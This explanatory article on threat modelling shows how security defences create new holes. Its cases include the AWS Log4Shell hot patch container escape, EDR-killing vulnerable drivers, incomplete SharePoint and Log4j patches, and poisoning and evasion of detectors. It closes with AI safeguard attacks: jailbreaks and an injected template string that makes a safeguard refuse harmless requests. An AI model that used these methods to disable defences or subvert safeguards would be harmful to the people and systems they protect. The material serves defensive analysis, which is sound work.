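# Why security defences create new vulnerabilities, and how to re-run a threat model after each change

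## What is a threat model, and what does a new defence change in it?

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system to work out how someone could attack or misuse it, then deciding what to do about the problems found. Engineers mostly do it for software, but the same reasoning applies to a house or a car. The result is a threat model, a structured account of what the system is, what can go wrong, what its owners do about it and whether that was enough. Much of what the owners do is add defences, such as passwords, spam filters, locks and rules for staff. Security writers also call these mitigations, controls, safeguards or countermeasures, and the differences rarely matter.

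Once installed, a defence is part of the system. It has its own code or moving parts, it may hold secrets, honest people have to deal with it every day, and attackers can study it. A password system keeps strangers out of an account, but it also creates a file of passwords that somebody may want to steal. The University of Wisconsin's *Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a course chapter, warns that an elaborate defence against a serious risk is sometimes best left out, partly because it "might introduce new bugs and likely degrade performance". Engineers usually draw up the threat model before they add the defences, so the model describes the system without them.

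### A small system in words

*Threat Modeling*, an article written at Microsoft in 2006 by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, works through the example of an invented company called Fabrikam. Salespeople carry laptops that hold accounting files and send them over the internet to a central server. A program on the server collects the files, checks them against a list of the sales force's machines, computes sales figures and writes them to a database. Somebody reads weekly reports from the database. The article's first diagram left that reader out because the customer had never mentioned one, and the article treats the omission as an error. The data is just as worth stealing when it is read in reports, even though a designer may consider that step out of scope.

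An asset is anything valuable. The assets here include the sales figures, the list of salespeople, which a competitor might want, and the server's ability to produce a report on time. An attacker is anyone who might go after an asset, including Fabrikam's own staff. In the article's example, two salespeople, Vishal and Eric, are competing for a trip to Hawaii, and Eric submits the same sales twice. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the consortium that writes web standards, distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. A threat is an event or action that could do damage (Eric inflating his figures), a vulnerability is the weakness that allows it (the server accepts repeats), and an attack is the act of exploiting that weakness. The guide uses "harm" for damage to people.

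A trust boundary, a line that data crosses between parties with different privileges, runs between the laptops and the server. Fabrikam controls the server but cannot be sure what is on the other end of the connection, which might be Vishal's laptop or a stranger's. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the *attack surface* as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. For Fabrikam's server, that includes at least the address that accepts files and whatever the managers use to read reports.

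To stop Eric, Fabrikam could give each file what is effectively a random number and have the server reject repeats. Some risk would remain, and the company would have to decide whether to accept it or use a stronger defence. NIST defines *residual risk* as the portion of risk that remains after security measures are in place.

### Four questions and six kinds of threat

Much current threat modelling follows four questions. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) says he worked out their wording between 2006 and 2014. The first, "What are we working on?", calls for a description of the system, often a diagram of how data moves through it. The second, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately loose, so that people without security training can answer and the group avoids a long debate about what a threat is. The third, "What are we going to do about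 it?", allows answers other than a fix, since the owners can also remove a feature, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. Shostack gives the example of a firm that decides not to collect pictures of identity documents at sign-up, because it would then have to guard data that it never uses again. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", covers both effectiveness and efficiency. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners that includes Shostack, uses "good enough" instead. He grants that this helps beginners but thinks it draws attention away from the long run.

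He also prefers "working on" to "building", because asking what a team is building invites it to re-examine the finished parts as well, and the team then gets stuck on old decisions. That seems sensible for an ordinary feature, but his wording needs some care when the team is working on a defence, because the defence may disrupt something that other people finished years ago.

Hernan and colleagues use STRIDE to give more structure to the question "What can go wrong?" STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which breaks a property that a secure system should have. All the examples below come from Fabrikam.

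| Threat | Property it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who its users are | Another company poses as Fabrikam's server and collects the files |
| Tampering | Integrity: only the right people change data, in the right ways | Someone alters sales figures on their way across the internet |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: nobody can act and later deny it | A salesperson overwrites old figures and claims not to have done so |
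| Information disclosure | Confidentiality: only the intended people see data | A competitor obtains the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Availability: the system is ready when people need it | An attacker keeps the sales force from reaching the server on the last day of a quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization: users can do only what the owners allow | An attacker gets the collection program to run code of the attacker's own |

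The article acknowledges that working through every part of the diagram this way does not prove a system secure. Parts that each resist spoofing may still be open to it once someone connects them. Threats often appear only then, according to the article, mostly because joining systems breaks the assumptions each one relied on, as when someone puts an old internal system on the internet. Installing a defence also connects it to an existing system, though people seldom think of it that way.

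### The thief and the steering wheel

Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, uses a car to explain what he calls second- and third-order threats, in which an attacker tries to get past the defences against the most immediate threats. A thief who breaks the window gets into the car but still has no key, so the thief jumps the ignition. The owner can add a steering-wheel lock, which keeps the wheel from turning and which Shostack counts as a second-order mitigation.

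The lock's bar is hardened steel, but it clamps onto a steering wheel whose rim is much softer. A thief with a hacksaw can cut through the rim and slide the bar off. The lock therefore depends on the strength of the rim, which its makers never designed for security. Before the owner bought the lock, nobody had a reason to saw through a steering wheel, so no list of threats to the car would have included it.

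The lock is still a reasonable purchase, because sawing takes time, makes noise and requires a saw, and many thieves will not bother. But the strength of the new defence depends on a part the owner did not buy and may not have inspected.

Shostack's definition of "second-order threat" covers ways of getting past a defence. It is useful to extend the term to attacks on the defence that don't aim to get past it. Somebody with a grudge could squirt glue into the lock and leave the owner with a car that won't steer. Nothing is stolen, but the attack is possible only because the lock is there.

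### Why the earlier answers come into doubt

Suppose Fabrikam worries about spoofing and adds a login. Every salesperson gets a password, and five wrong guesses lock the account until the next morning. This changes the answer to "What are we working on?", because the diagram now needs a login program, a file of passwords, a data flow from the laptops to the program and another between the program and the file. Hernan and colleagues say that a running program is open to all six STRIDE threats, while files and data flows are mainly open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. That makes 6 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 new combinations of part and threat to check, not counting any effects the login has on the older parts.

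One of the fifteen is easy to find. Eric knows Vishal's username. On the last day of the quarter he types five wrong passwords, which locks the account, and Vishal cannot submit his sales until the quarter is over. Fabrikam already had denial of service on its list, but it was probably thinking of a flood of traffic, which takes some skill and equipment. With the lockout, an attacker needs only a username and a minute at a keyboard. If the company had earlier accepted denial of service as a residual risk, it did so when the attack was harder to carry out.

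The doubt about the description therefore extends to everything based on it. The list of what can go wrong was written for a server without a login, and the decisions about what to do and the verdict on whether the job was a good one both followed from that list. Some of the old work is still right. Someone can still alter figures in transit, and the login does keep strangers away from the collection program, so the attack surface shrinks in one place while it grows in another. But nobody can tell which old answers still hold without checking them again. Shostack advises revisiting the model shortly before delivery for much this reason, in case the team has made decisions that "accidentally altered the reality underlying the model". W3C describes the best threat models as living documents, which need updating when somebody modifies or adds functionality, and a defence is added functionality.

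### Seven kinds of unintended harm

STRIDE is a list of things attackers do. Some problems that defences cause involve no attacker or affect people outside the system, and a different list is more helpful for those. *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures* (Chua, Parkin and colleagues, 2019) sorts the side effects of defences into seven categories.

Displacement happens when a defence moves crime to other places, times, targets, methods, perpetrators or offences. For instance, new online drug markets appeared after the police closed Silk Road. Amplification is worse, because the defence increases the behaviour it was meant to prevent. An abusive partner who learns that the victim is trying to cut contact may become more violent, and an attempt to take down a web page may make more people want to see and share it.

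Insecure norms are bad habits that a defence encourages. Employees who believe that a filter catches every fraudulent email stop looking closely at the ones that arrive. Additional costs are the time or money that a defence demands of particular people, such as the staff who read abuse reports by hand. Misclassification happens wherever a defence sorts people or content into good and bad, because it will label some of the good as bad. The paper mentions dating sites whose screening may shut out honest users from West Africa.

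Misuse means that someone deliberately uses the defence to cause harm, for example by filing false abuse reports against a person they dislike. Disruption means that one defence interferes with another. For example, if a victim whose partner tracks them through their phone follows advice to throw the phone away, they also lose the evidence for a prosecution.

A single defence can fall into several of the seven categories. Identity checks are among the paper's examples for four of them: they get people used to handing over personal data, a company may sell that data to advertisers, people without documents cannot pass, and people who relied on a pseudonym to escape abuse lose it.

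The list came out of five case studies: intimate partner abuse, disinformation campaigns, fraud by someone posing as a chief executive, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up information such as passwords) and dating fraud. Each case study starts with a short invented scenario. The authors then go through possible defences, note what harm each could do, often citing earlier research, and group the harms. The collaboration began at a research seminar in mid-2019, according to *Consider unintended harms of cybersecurity controls*, a post by a co-author on the blog Bentham's Gaze.

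That is a reasonable way to build a checklist, but it cannot show how often any of the harms occurs. The authors picked complex cases in which harms were easy to observe, so defences that worked quietly were unlikely to be included. They call the range of harms in the case studies limited, say that the categories also draw on "sundry others" which they do not list, and leave open how likely or severe each harm is and how to weigh it against the benefits. When they apply the framework, recast as eight probe questions, to two defences against cyberbullying, they fill in every heading both times, though much of what they write says that a harm "may" or "could" follow. The list is useful for prompting ideas, but because every heading tends to get an entry, an entry under "amplification" is weak evidence that anything has got worse.

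The cases also leave out bugs in security products. All five concern people who deceive or hurt other people. Misuse comes closest, but an attacker who exploits a bug is taking advantage of the defender's accident, not misusing a sound defence. Chua and colleagues do propose counting the risks that defences create as part of residual risk, which would cover bugs as well.

### Flaw, attack, shift and cost

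Fabrikam's login can go wrong in four ways that are easy to confuse. The first is a flaw in the defence, such as a programming error in the login program that lets someone in without a password. Shostack (2014), in *Requirements Cookbook*, reserves the word "vulnerability" for accidental flaws of this kind, which everyone agrees someone should fix, and distinguishes them from features that people can abuse.

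Eric's five wrong guesses are an attack on the defence, but they need no flaw in Shostack's sense, because the lockout works exactly as its designers intended. A programmer cannot simply patch it, since removing the lockout would let strangers guess passwords all night. Fabrikam has to choose how much of each problem to accept.

A competitor who can't get past the login may telephone a salesperson, pretend to be from the computer department and ask for the files by email. The login still works, but this attack bypasses it. Nothing in the login's records will look unusual, so Fabrikam could conclude that the threat has gone away.

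The password can also hinder legitimate users. If a salesperson forgets it in a hotel on the last evening of the quarter, the sales arrive late even though no attacker is involved. These users can be hard to see from the server. The post on Bentham's Gaze makes the same point about social media users whom a platform removes by mistake. Once they are gone, the platform's owner may never notice that they had a problem.

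## How can a security fix or tool open a new hole?

Fabrikam's login would be a small program with a limited job, but many real defences are large, read whatever an attacker sends them, and have more privileges on the machine than the software they protect. An attacker can therefore gain a lot from an error in one of them. Even a security tool without errors can do harm if the wrong person gets hold of it. A patch can also draw attention to a hole it only partly closes.

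### A repair that ran the attacker's program

In December 2021, security teams everywhere were dealing with Log4Shell, a flaw in the free library Log4j, which many Java programs use to keep logs. If a message contained an expression in a certain format, Log4j replaced it with a value it looked up, sometimes by contacting another computer. An attacker who got the right text into a log, perhaps by typing it as a username, could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The Apache Software Foundation, which publishes Log4j, rates the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum on a standard scale.

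The proper fix was to upgrade Log4j, but an organisation first had to find every program that contained the library. As a stopgap, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, released a hot patch. This is a program that injects a fix into other programs while they are running. *AWS's Log4Shell Hot Patch Vulnerable to Container Escape and Privilege Escalation* (Avrahami, 2022), written for Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains how the patch worked and what was wrong with it.

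The problem concerned containers. A container packages one application, and the host computer keeps it separate from other containers and from the host itself. Cloud customers rely on this separation when they run software they don't entirely trust.

The hot patch watched for any running program named "java". When it found one inside a container, it ran that container's copy of "java" twice, once to get the version number and once to inject the repair. It ran the copy as root, the account with full power over a Linux machine, and without most of the restrictions that normally confine a container's programs. An attacker who controlled a container could therefore take over the host by putting a malicious program named "java" in the container, which the hot patch would then run as root.

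The container did not need to hold real Java software. The escape also worked from containers that ran without a root user, and on Bottlerocket, AWS's hardened version of Linux. A server with no Java was safe from Log4Shell, but if its owner installed the hot patch as a precaution, any container on that server could take control of it. On machines without containers, a program with few privileges could use the same method to become root.

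In a threat model, the edge of a container is a trust boundary. The hot patch crossed that boundary from the privileged side and ran programs it found in the container, checking only their file names. A diagram that included the hot patch would have shown an arrow crossing the boundary. Avrahami adds the case to a long list of container escapes caused by host programs interacting directly with containers, sometimes just to copy files.

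AWS released the hot patch on 14 December. Unit 42 noticed the problem on 20 December and reported it the next day, and AWS published a fix on 23 December. Four days later Unit 42 reported ways around the fix. The researchers were still pointing out problems on 4 April 2022, and the final versions came out on 19 April, about four months after the original release. Meanwhile the hot patch spread, because from 17 December anyone who installed Java on Amazon's version of Linux got it by default. Avrahami also suspects that many users left it running after updating their applications, since they had little reason to remove it.

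His attack was a demonstration, but attackers have also exploited flaws in security and networking products. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counts zero-days each year, which it defines as flaws exploited maliciously before a patch was publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025. Of these, 43 were in products for organisations, including 21 in security and networking products, nearly a quarter of the total. The common errors in those products were elementary, such as failing to check input or a user's permissions.

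The 21 include networking equipment that nobody bought as a defence, so the number for security products alone may be smaller. The count also doesn't show that security products are more likely than other software to contain flaws, because it isn't adjusted for how many products of each kind are in use or how closely attackers examine them. But it probably misses some cases, because most routers and security appliances cannot run the monitoring software that would reveal a break-in on an ordinary computer. Charrier and colleagues think their figure of 14 zero-days in devices at the edge of a network is too low for this reason.

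In the group's figures, browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days, down markedly from 2021 and 2022. The group takes this as a sign that browser makers' hardening is working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding.

### Drivers from somebody else's antivirus

A defence can also hurt people who never installed it. Many organisations run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches each computer for suspicious behaviour and stops programs that appear malicious. Ransomware is hard to hide from EDR because it has to alter many files quickly. Ransomware gangs therefore often run a separate program first to switch the EDR off.

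EDR software resists ordinary attempts to shut it down, so the attacker often tries to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else. Drivers run in the kernel, and Windows normally loads one only if it has a valid digital signature from a recognised publisher. Security companies have such signatures, and they write drivers that can stop other programs because their products have to stop malware. Some of these drivers have a flaw that lets an outside program send them commands.

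The attacker already has high privileges on one of the victim's computers and uses them to copy over and install a flawed driver. Windows accepts the driver because its signature is genuine. The attacker's program then sends the driver the names of the EDR's processes, the driver ends those processes, and the attacker starts encrypting files. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver".

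In February 2025, the Slovak security company ESET saw attackers abuse the driver of an old antivirus product, ThreatFire, in a Monti ransomware attack. The attackers had rewritten TfSysMon-Killer, a publicly available program that abuses this driver. They brought the driver with them, so the victim did not need to have been a ThreatFire customer.

By 2026 ESET knew of almost 90 such "EDR killers" in real attacks. Of these, 54 depended on vulnerable drivers, and they used 35 different ones. A Baidu Antivirus driver appears in at least five tools, and a public demonstration that inspired another tool used a driver from Avast. Some of the drivers don't come from security products, such as the one from ThrottleStop, a utility for adjusting laptop processors, so the total of 35 measures the abuse of signed drivers in general. ESET reports that a gang called Warlock has brought dozens of EDR killers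 into a single intrusion and tried them until one worked.

Another 15 of the tools in ESET's count are anti-rootkit programs or other freely available software. A rootkit is malware that hides in the kernel, and a program that removes rootkits must be able to end processes that protect themselves. GMER, a well-known example, lets the user do this through a graphical interface. Ending protected processes is its intended function, so there is no flaw for a programmer to fix. In Shostack's terms, this is an abusable feature rather than a vulnerability.

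The flawed drivers are difficult to get rid of. A company can fix its driver, but signed copies of the old version still exist. According to ESET, blocking them can disrupt old or specialised business software that depends on them. Withdrawing the certificate behind a signature does not always stop a driver from loading. *Unveiling BYOVD threats* (Monzani, Parata and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public services analysts use to test suspicious files mostly monitor ordinary programs, so they tend to miss activity in the kernel.

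The driver helps an attacker who is already inside the network and has high privileges, by removing the software most likely to notice them. It doesn't help them get in. Still, a company that relies on EDR should list signed drivers as a threat, including drivers from products it has never bought.

### Patches that block one form of an attack

A patch that contains no new error can still fail if it blocks the reported attack but leaves the cause in place. Microsoft did this on 8 July 2025, when it patched two flaws in SharePoint, its software for sharing documents within an organisation. One flaw let a request skip the login, and the other made the server run code hidden in the data it received. Rapid7 describes how a team had combined the two at a hacking contest that May, in an attack that became known as ToolShell.

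Kaspersky's *ToolShell* examines the two patches. SharePoint had been skipping its login checks for any request that claimed to come from the sign-out page. After the patch, it still skipped them unless the request was for the page used in the attack, which it recognised by the end of the address. Kaspersky's researchers added a slash to the end of the address, and the patched server let them through.

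The patch for the other flaw had a different weakness. SharePoint was supposed to inspect incoming data for dangerous object types, but it missed those inside lists. Microsoft left the inspection unchanged and instead marked as unsafe one component that the attack relied on. This change took effect only if an administrator manually ran a configuration program after the update, a step that Microsoft's guidance on the flaw did not mention. When Kaspersky tried the attack, with the extra slash, on a test server that had the July updates but not the manual step, the full attack still worked.

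Widespread attacks began around 18 July. Rapid7 cites independent researchers who confirmed more than 400 compromised servers between 17 and 21 July. Microsoft concedes in *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025) that the earlier update had only "partially addressed" the flaws under attack.

It is less clear how many of the victims had installed that update. Trellix, another security company, says the attackers used variants that got around the July patches. But the attack that Kaspersky captured relied on the original flaws, and Kaspersky's own researchers added the slash. Rapid7 also reports that Microsoft said nobody had used the login bypass in real attacks. Some of the 400 may not have patched.

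Microsoft's next updates, from 20 July onwards, dealt with the causes. The first patch had named one forbidden page and left every other page as it was, but SharePoint now waives the login checks only for a short list of permitted pages. A reviewer can check whether a patch lists what is forbidden or what is allowed without knowing much about the attack. SharePoint's data inspection now also covers objects inside lists. Kaspersky found that the attack on this inspection was almost identical to one Microsoft had patched in 2020, except that the dangerous object now sat in a list.

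Only part of the Log4j patch story is an example of a security fix opening a new hole, though people often tell it that way. Apache released four patched versions in succession.

| Log4j version | What it dealt with | Severity | Relation to Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | Log4Shell itself | 10.0 | The original flaw |
| 2.16.0 | Running an attacker's code through lookups, in some non-default configurations | 9.0 | The fix in 2.15.0 was incomplete |
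| 2.17.0 | A lookup that refers to itself and crashes the program | 5.9 | Same feature, different fault |
| 2.17.1 | Running code by means of an altered logging configuration | 6.6 | Similar method, but the attacker must already be able to edit the configuration |

Log4j 2.15.0 restricted the network lookups but did not remove them. When Apache released 2.16.0 on 13 December, the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* described the remaining gap as a way to crash a program. Apache's list of flaws now says that the gap also let an attacker run code. A company that had put off the second update because it could tolerate a crash was therefore taking a bigger risk than it knew. TechTarget counted 2.17.0 as the third patch in a week and a half.

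The faults fixed in 2.17.0 and 2.17.1, by contrast, had been in Log4j 2 since its early test versions, so the patches did not create them. Researchers found both faults after Log4Shell gave them a reason to study the library.

Four years later much the same thing happened with React, a popular library for building websites. One of its features, React Server Components, runs parts of a page on the server. On 3 December 2025 the React team disclosed a flaw in it, soon known as React2Shell, which also scored 10.0. An attacker could run code on the server with one request and no login, according to Sonatype's *Three New React Vulnerabilities Surface on the Heels of React2Shell*. Researchers then tried to break the patch. They couldn't, but they found other flaws close by.

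According to React (2025), a researcher reported on the day of the disclosure that a server could be made to reveal the source code of some of its functions, along with any passwords written into it. A day later another researcher reported a request that sent the server into an endless loop. React patched both on 11 December, discovered the same day that it had missed a case of the loop, and issued a further fix. On 26 January 2026 it patched more flaws that could crash or overload the server and told everyone who had installed the December versions to update again. A proposed addition to React's post, dated 8 April, calls the January fixes incomplete as well. Rankiteo's *React*, a brief incident record, lists another flaw of the same type with its own set of patched versions.

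So the patch for the dangerous flaw was sound, but React needed several attempts to fix the less dangerous one. The React team writes that follow-up discoveries are "generally a sign of a healthy response cycle". It has an obvious interest in that view, but the severity scores support it, as Orca Security lists the December follow-ups at 7.5 and 5.3. Website owners still faced at least three updates in less than eight weeks, and nobody could say whether more flaws would follow.

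### How often fixes fail

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often patches go wrong, because people rarely write about the patches that work. Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect in a way that affected users. Of the incorrect fixes, 43% led to crashes, hangs, corrupted data or security problems, so very roughly 6% to 10% of all the sampled fixes caused problems this serious. Most of the sampled fixes were for ordinary bugs rather than security flaws.

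*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) covers more than 4,000 security fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes failed to close the hole completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software in some other way. The true rates in both studies are probably higher, because bad fixes that nobody has noticed are counted as good.

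Google's Project Zero team hunts for unknown flaws. Its report *2022 0-day In-the-Wild Exploitation…so far* (Stone, 2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days detected in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the full year, Google counted 17 such variants out of 41 zero-days.

Li and Paxson measured the share of patches that were faulty, while Stone measured the share of attacks that could be traced to an earlier patch. Stone's figure doesn't mean that half of all patches fail, because a small share of bad patches can account for a large share of attacks. If vendors issue 1,000 security patches and 70 are incomplete, attackers can ignore the other 930 and concentrate on the 70, where somebody has already shown that there is something worth finding. Stone thought more thorough patches and tests could have prevented at least half of the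 zero-days.

All of these counts predate the widespread use of AI systems to write patches. An AI system given a description of one attack and told to stop it could easily repeat Microsoft's mistake of July 2025, but the rates for human programmers do not show how often that happens.

### What an attacker learns from a patch

Anyone with both the old and new versions of a program can compare them and see what changed. Suppose the old version accepts a username of any length and the new one refuses names longer than 64 characters. An attacker who notices this knows that a long name does something bad in the old version and which part of the code to study. If the program is open source, the comparison takes minutes. For a commercial program, the attacker has to work from the machine code, which is slower but possible.

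Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008) automated much of that work in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*. Many patches add a check that rejects dangerous input. The researchers' system compared the two versions of a program to find the new check, worked out an input that would reach the check and fail it, and gave that input to the old version, which lacked the check. Using patches from Windows Update, it produced attacks on five Microsoft programs. The researchers acknowledged that the method does not suit every flaw. Their main worry was that Microsoft distributed patches over a period of time, so someone who received a patch early could attack computers still waiting for it.

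In open-source projects, a programmer usually has to put a fix into the public code before the project can release and announce a new version. Li and Paxson found that attackers who monitor public code could often get a head start of weeks or months.

Defenders read patches too, and they found most of the follow-up React flaws that way. Researchers discovered the December flaws while examining the React2Shell patches, according to Next.js (2025), a framework built on React. But Sonatype reports that scanning for vulnerable servers began within hours of the disclosure. In the SharePoint case, a security firm reproduced the ToolShell attack on 14 July, six days after the patch, and mass attacks began four days later, according to Trellix's chronology.

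The gap between the disclosure of a flaw and its widespread use by several groups seems to be shrinking, according to Charrier and colleagues. They connect this with Chinese-linked espionage groups, which appear to have become quicker at writing attacks and sharing them with one another. They expect attackers to use AI in 2026 to find flaws and write attacks faster.

Google has since reported the first case in which it believes an attacker used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, apparently for use on a wide scale, which suggests that they were right about the writing. By definition, the attacker had no patch to work from. A patch makes the job easier by narrowing the search to a few lines of code, so AI should help at least as much there. This is an inference from one case, and it doesn't show how many hours or days attackers save.

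### Is it safer not to patch?

Patching a hole that attackers already know about is still better than leaving the system alone, even though patches sometimes fail, emergency repairs can open new holes, and the patch itself helps attackers. An administrator who decides against patching because of these risks goes wrong mostly by comparing the patched system with the system as it was before the patch came out. Once the patch is public, an unpatched server is easier to attack than it was the day before, and Kaspersky warns that a delay of even a few hours can matter.

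An incomplete patch also usually leaves its owner no worse off than before. A SharePoint server with the July patch was open to a modified form of the attack, while an unpatched server was open to both the modified and original forms. The main danger is that the owner thinks the hole is fixed and does not install the next update. By Li and Paxson's figures, about 93% of security fixes close the hole completely.

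The AWS hot patch is a harder test because it created a new hole, though one that was harder to reach than Log4Shell. An attacker anywhere on the internet could exploit Log4Shell by getting a line of text into a log, while exploiting the hot patch required already having a program or container running on the machine. Avrahami had reason to stress the danger of the hole he had found, yet he tells readers to finish patching Log4Shell first. He also credits the hot patch with stopping "countless attacks", although he gives no number.

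The best evidence on the administrator's side comes from the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which found that attackers had generally used the Log4j flaw less than many experts had predicted (as reported in Help Net Security's *How to address the ongoing risk of Log4j exploitation*, 2022). At-Bay, an insurance firm, had reached a similar conclusion and attributed it mainly to other flaws that suited attackers better. Some organisations that never patched must have avoided harm. But defenders had made a considerable effort to find and patch Log4j, which may partly explain the low level of attacks. The board also expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

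The objection is stronger when the defence doesn't address a known hole. Somebody who adds a security appliance or monitoring tool for general peace of mind takes on its flaws in exchange for a benefit that is hard to estimate. The same is true of keeping an emergency repair in place after the proper one has arrived. Rushing a fix can also break things. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, briefly broke part of its own network while changing its filters to block React2Shell.

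When a hole is under active attack, it is sensible to patch at once and treat the patched system as unexamined. In the SharePoint case, that meant checking whether the update needed a manual step and watching for a second update. It also meant replacing the server's cryptographic keys, a step Microsoft called critical, because an intruder who had copied the old keys could use them to get back in after the patch. For the AWS hot patch, it meant removing the hot patch once every copy of Log4j was up to date. But customers who ran clusters of machines had often installed it through a separate distribution tool, and Avrahami warns that deleting the tool left the hot patch running on the machines.

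## How do attackers turn on the detector itself?

The holes in the AWS hot patch and the SharePoint updates were mistakes that programmers eventually corrected, but attackers can exploit a detector even when its code contains no mistakes. A detector is a defence that sorts inputs, actions or users into allowed and suspicious. Examples include spam filters, banks' fraud checks and programs that screen requests to AI models. Detectors work from limited evidence, so they sometimes miss a harmful case (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Attackers can exploit both kinds of error. Fabrikam's lockout was a crude detector of password guessing, and Eric got what he wanted by causing a false positive.

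The table sorts these attacks by what the attacker wants, with a spam filter as the example.

| Attack | What the attacker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | To get something harmful through | A fraudulent email that reads like an ordinary invoice |
| Poisoning | To corrupt what the filter learns from | Junk mail full of everyday words, so that the filter starts to distrust them |
| Induced false positives | To have the filter block harmless mail | A phrase slipped into a rival's email template that the filter always rejects |
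| Forgery | To make an innocent party look guilty | Junk mail that appears to come from the rival |
| Probing | To learn where the filter draws the line | Test messages sent to the attacker's own account |
| Flooding | To exhaust the people who check doubtful cases | Thousands of borderline messages on the night of the real attack |

The classes overlap, since an attacker can poison a filter either to let junk in or to keep legitimate mail out. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) therefore classify each attack on a spam filter by three separate questions: whether the attacker influences the training or only sends messages to the finished filter, whether the resulting errors admit junk or block legitimate mail, and whether the attack targets one kind of message or all of them.

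### Evasion

Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) note that before spam filters were common, spam often contained a plain sales pitch because nobody had a reason to disguise it. Similarly, they say, the first systems that wrote blocking rules for computer worms did very well against attackers who were not trying to avoid them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) measured how much a detector's success can depend on what the attacker doesn't know. An adversarial example is an input, here a picture, with small changes that make an AI system misclassify it. Researchers had struggled to build systems that classified such pictures correctly, so some built detectors to reject the pictures instead. Carlini and Wagner studied ten of these detectors and considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. One attacker did not know the detector existed, another knew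 its type and training method, and the third knew everything about it.

Two of the detectors were neural networks trained on doctored pictures. On images of handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of the pictures from an attacker who was unaware of them. The fully informed attacker evaded both every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed against an undefended system. On small colour photographs, the same two detectors caught only 70% of the unaware attacker's pictures while flagging 40% of the harmless ones. All ten detectors could be evaded by attacks designed for them, although a few forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes.

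The attack is a search. Starting from a picture x, a program looks for a nearby picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term grows with the size of the change. The second is a penalty that stays high until the system gives the wrong answer the attacker wants, and c sets their balance. To beat a detector too, the attacker rewrites ℓ so that the penalty also stays high while the detector flags the picture. The detectors had learned what earlier doctored pictures looked like, but new ones could look different.

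A defender can retrain the detector on the inputs that got through. This helps as long as attackers reuse their methods, but the detector then learns from material the attackers wrote.

### Poisoning

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of a message's most informative words.

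The attacker sends emails full of ordinary words. Staff correctly label them as spam, and at the next retraining the filter gives thousands of everyday words higher spam scores, which makes legitimate messages containing those words look like spam too. In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack emails were enough to make the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. Those emails contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups.

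The attacker's 1% share of messages understates the size of the attack, because the emails were very long. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would hinder this version of the attack, though the researchers say an attacker could adapt to such checks.

A more careful attacker might try to block a single email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attack emails then need only the words that the bid is likely to contain. In a test with 300 attack emails, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targeted emails when the attacker guessed 30% of their words correctly. The test had only 20 targets, so the 60% figure is rough.

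The researchers tried two defences, one of which tests every email before the filter learns from it. The test trains small filters with and without the email and compares their mistakes on messages whose correct labels are known. It caught all the dictionary-style emails and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. But it missed the emails aimed at a single bid, because the bid had not arrived yet and the damage did not show up on older mail. The test also depends on a sample of mail that the defender trusts, and anyone who can get messages into that sample can influence the result.

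The other defence adjusts the filter's cut-off points as scores shift. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but nearly all the spam ended up under "unsure", where the user had to sort it by hand.

### False positives on purpose

Some defences write their own blocking rules, so an attacker may not have to wait for a weekly retraining. In the early 2000s researchers built systems that watched a network for new worms, extracted a pattern from suspicious traffic and blocked everything that contained it. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed how to turn such a system against its owner. The attacker's machine first misbehaves until the system marks it as suspicious, then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests. The system derives a rule from that traffic and blocks such requests from everyone on the network.

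A defender can check each new rule against a stored sample of normal traffic and discard any rule that would block that traffic. The follow-up paper, *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (2007), presents two attacks that get around this check if the normal traffic has certain common characteristics. In experiments with two rule-writing systems, the attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. A person could approve each rule before it takes effect, but a fast worm would keep spreading in the meantime.

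AI safeguards have a similar weakness. Much of the research on them concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get an AI model to produce what its developer has tried to prevent. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) examines the opposite error, in which a safeguard refuses harmless requests. Many programs wrap a user's question in a fixed template before sending it to an AI model. If an attacker can add a short string of words to the template, the safeguard may treat every request from that user as dangerous and refuse it.

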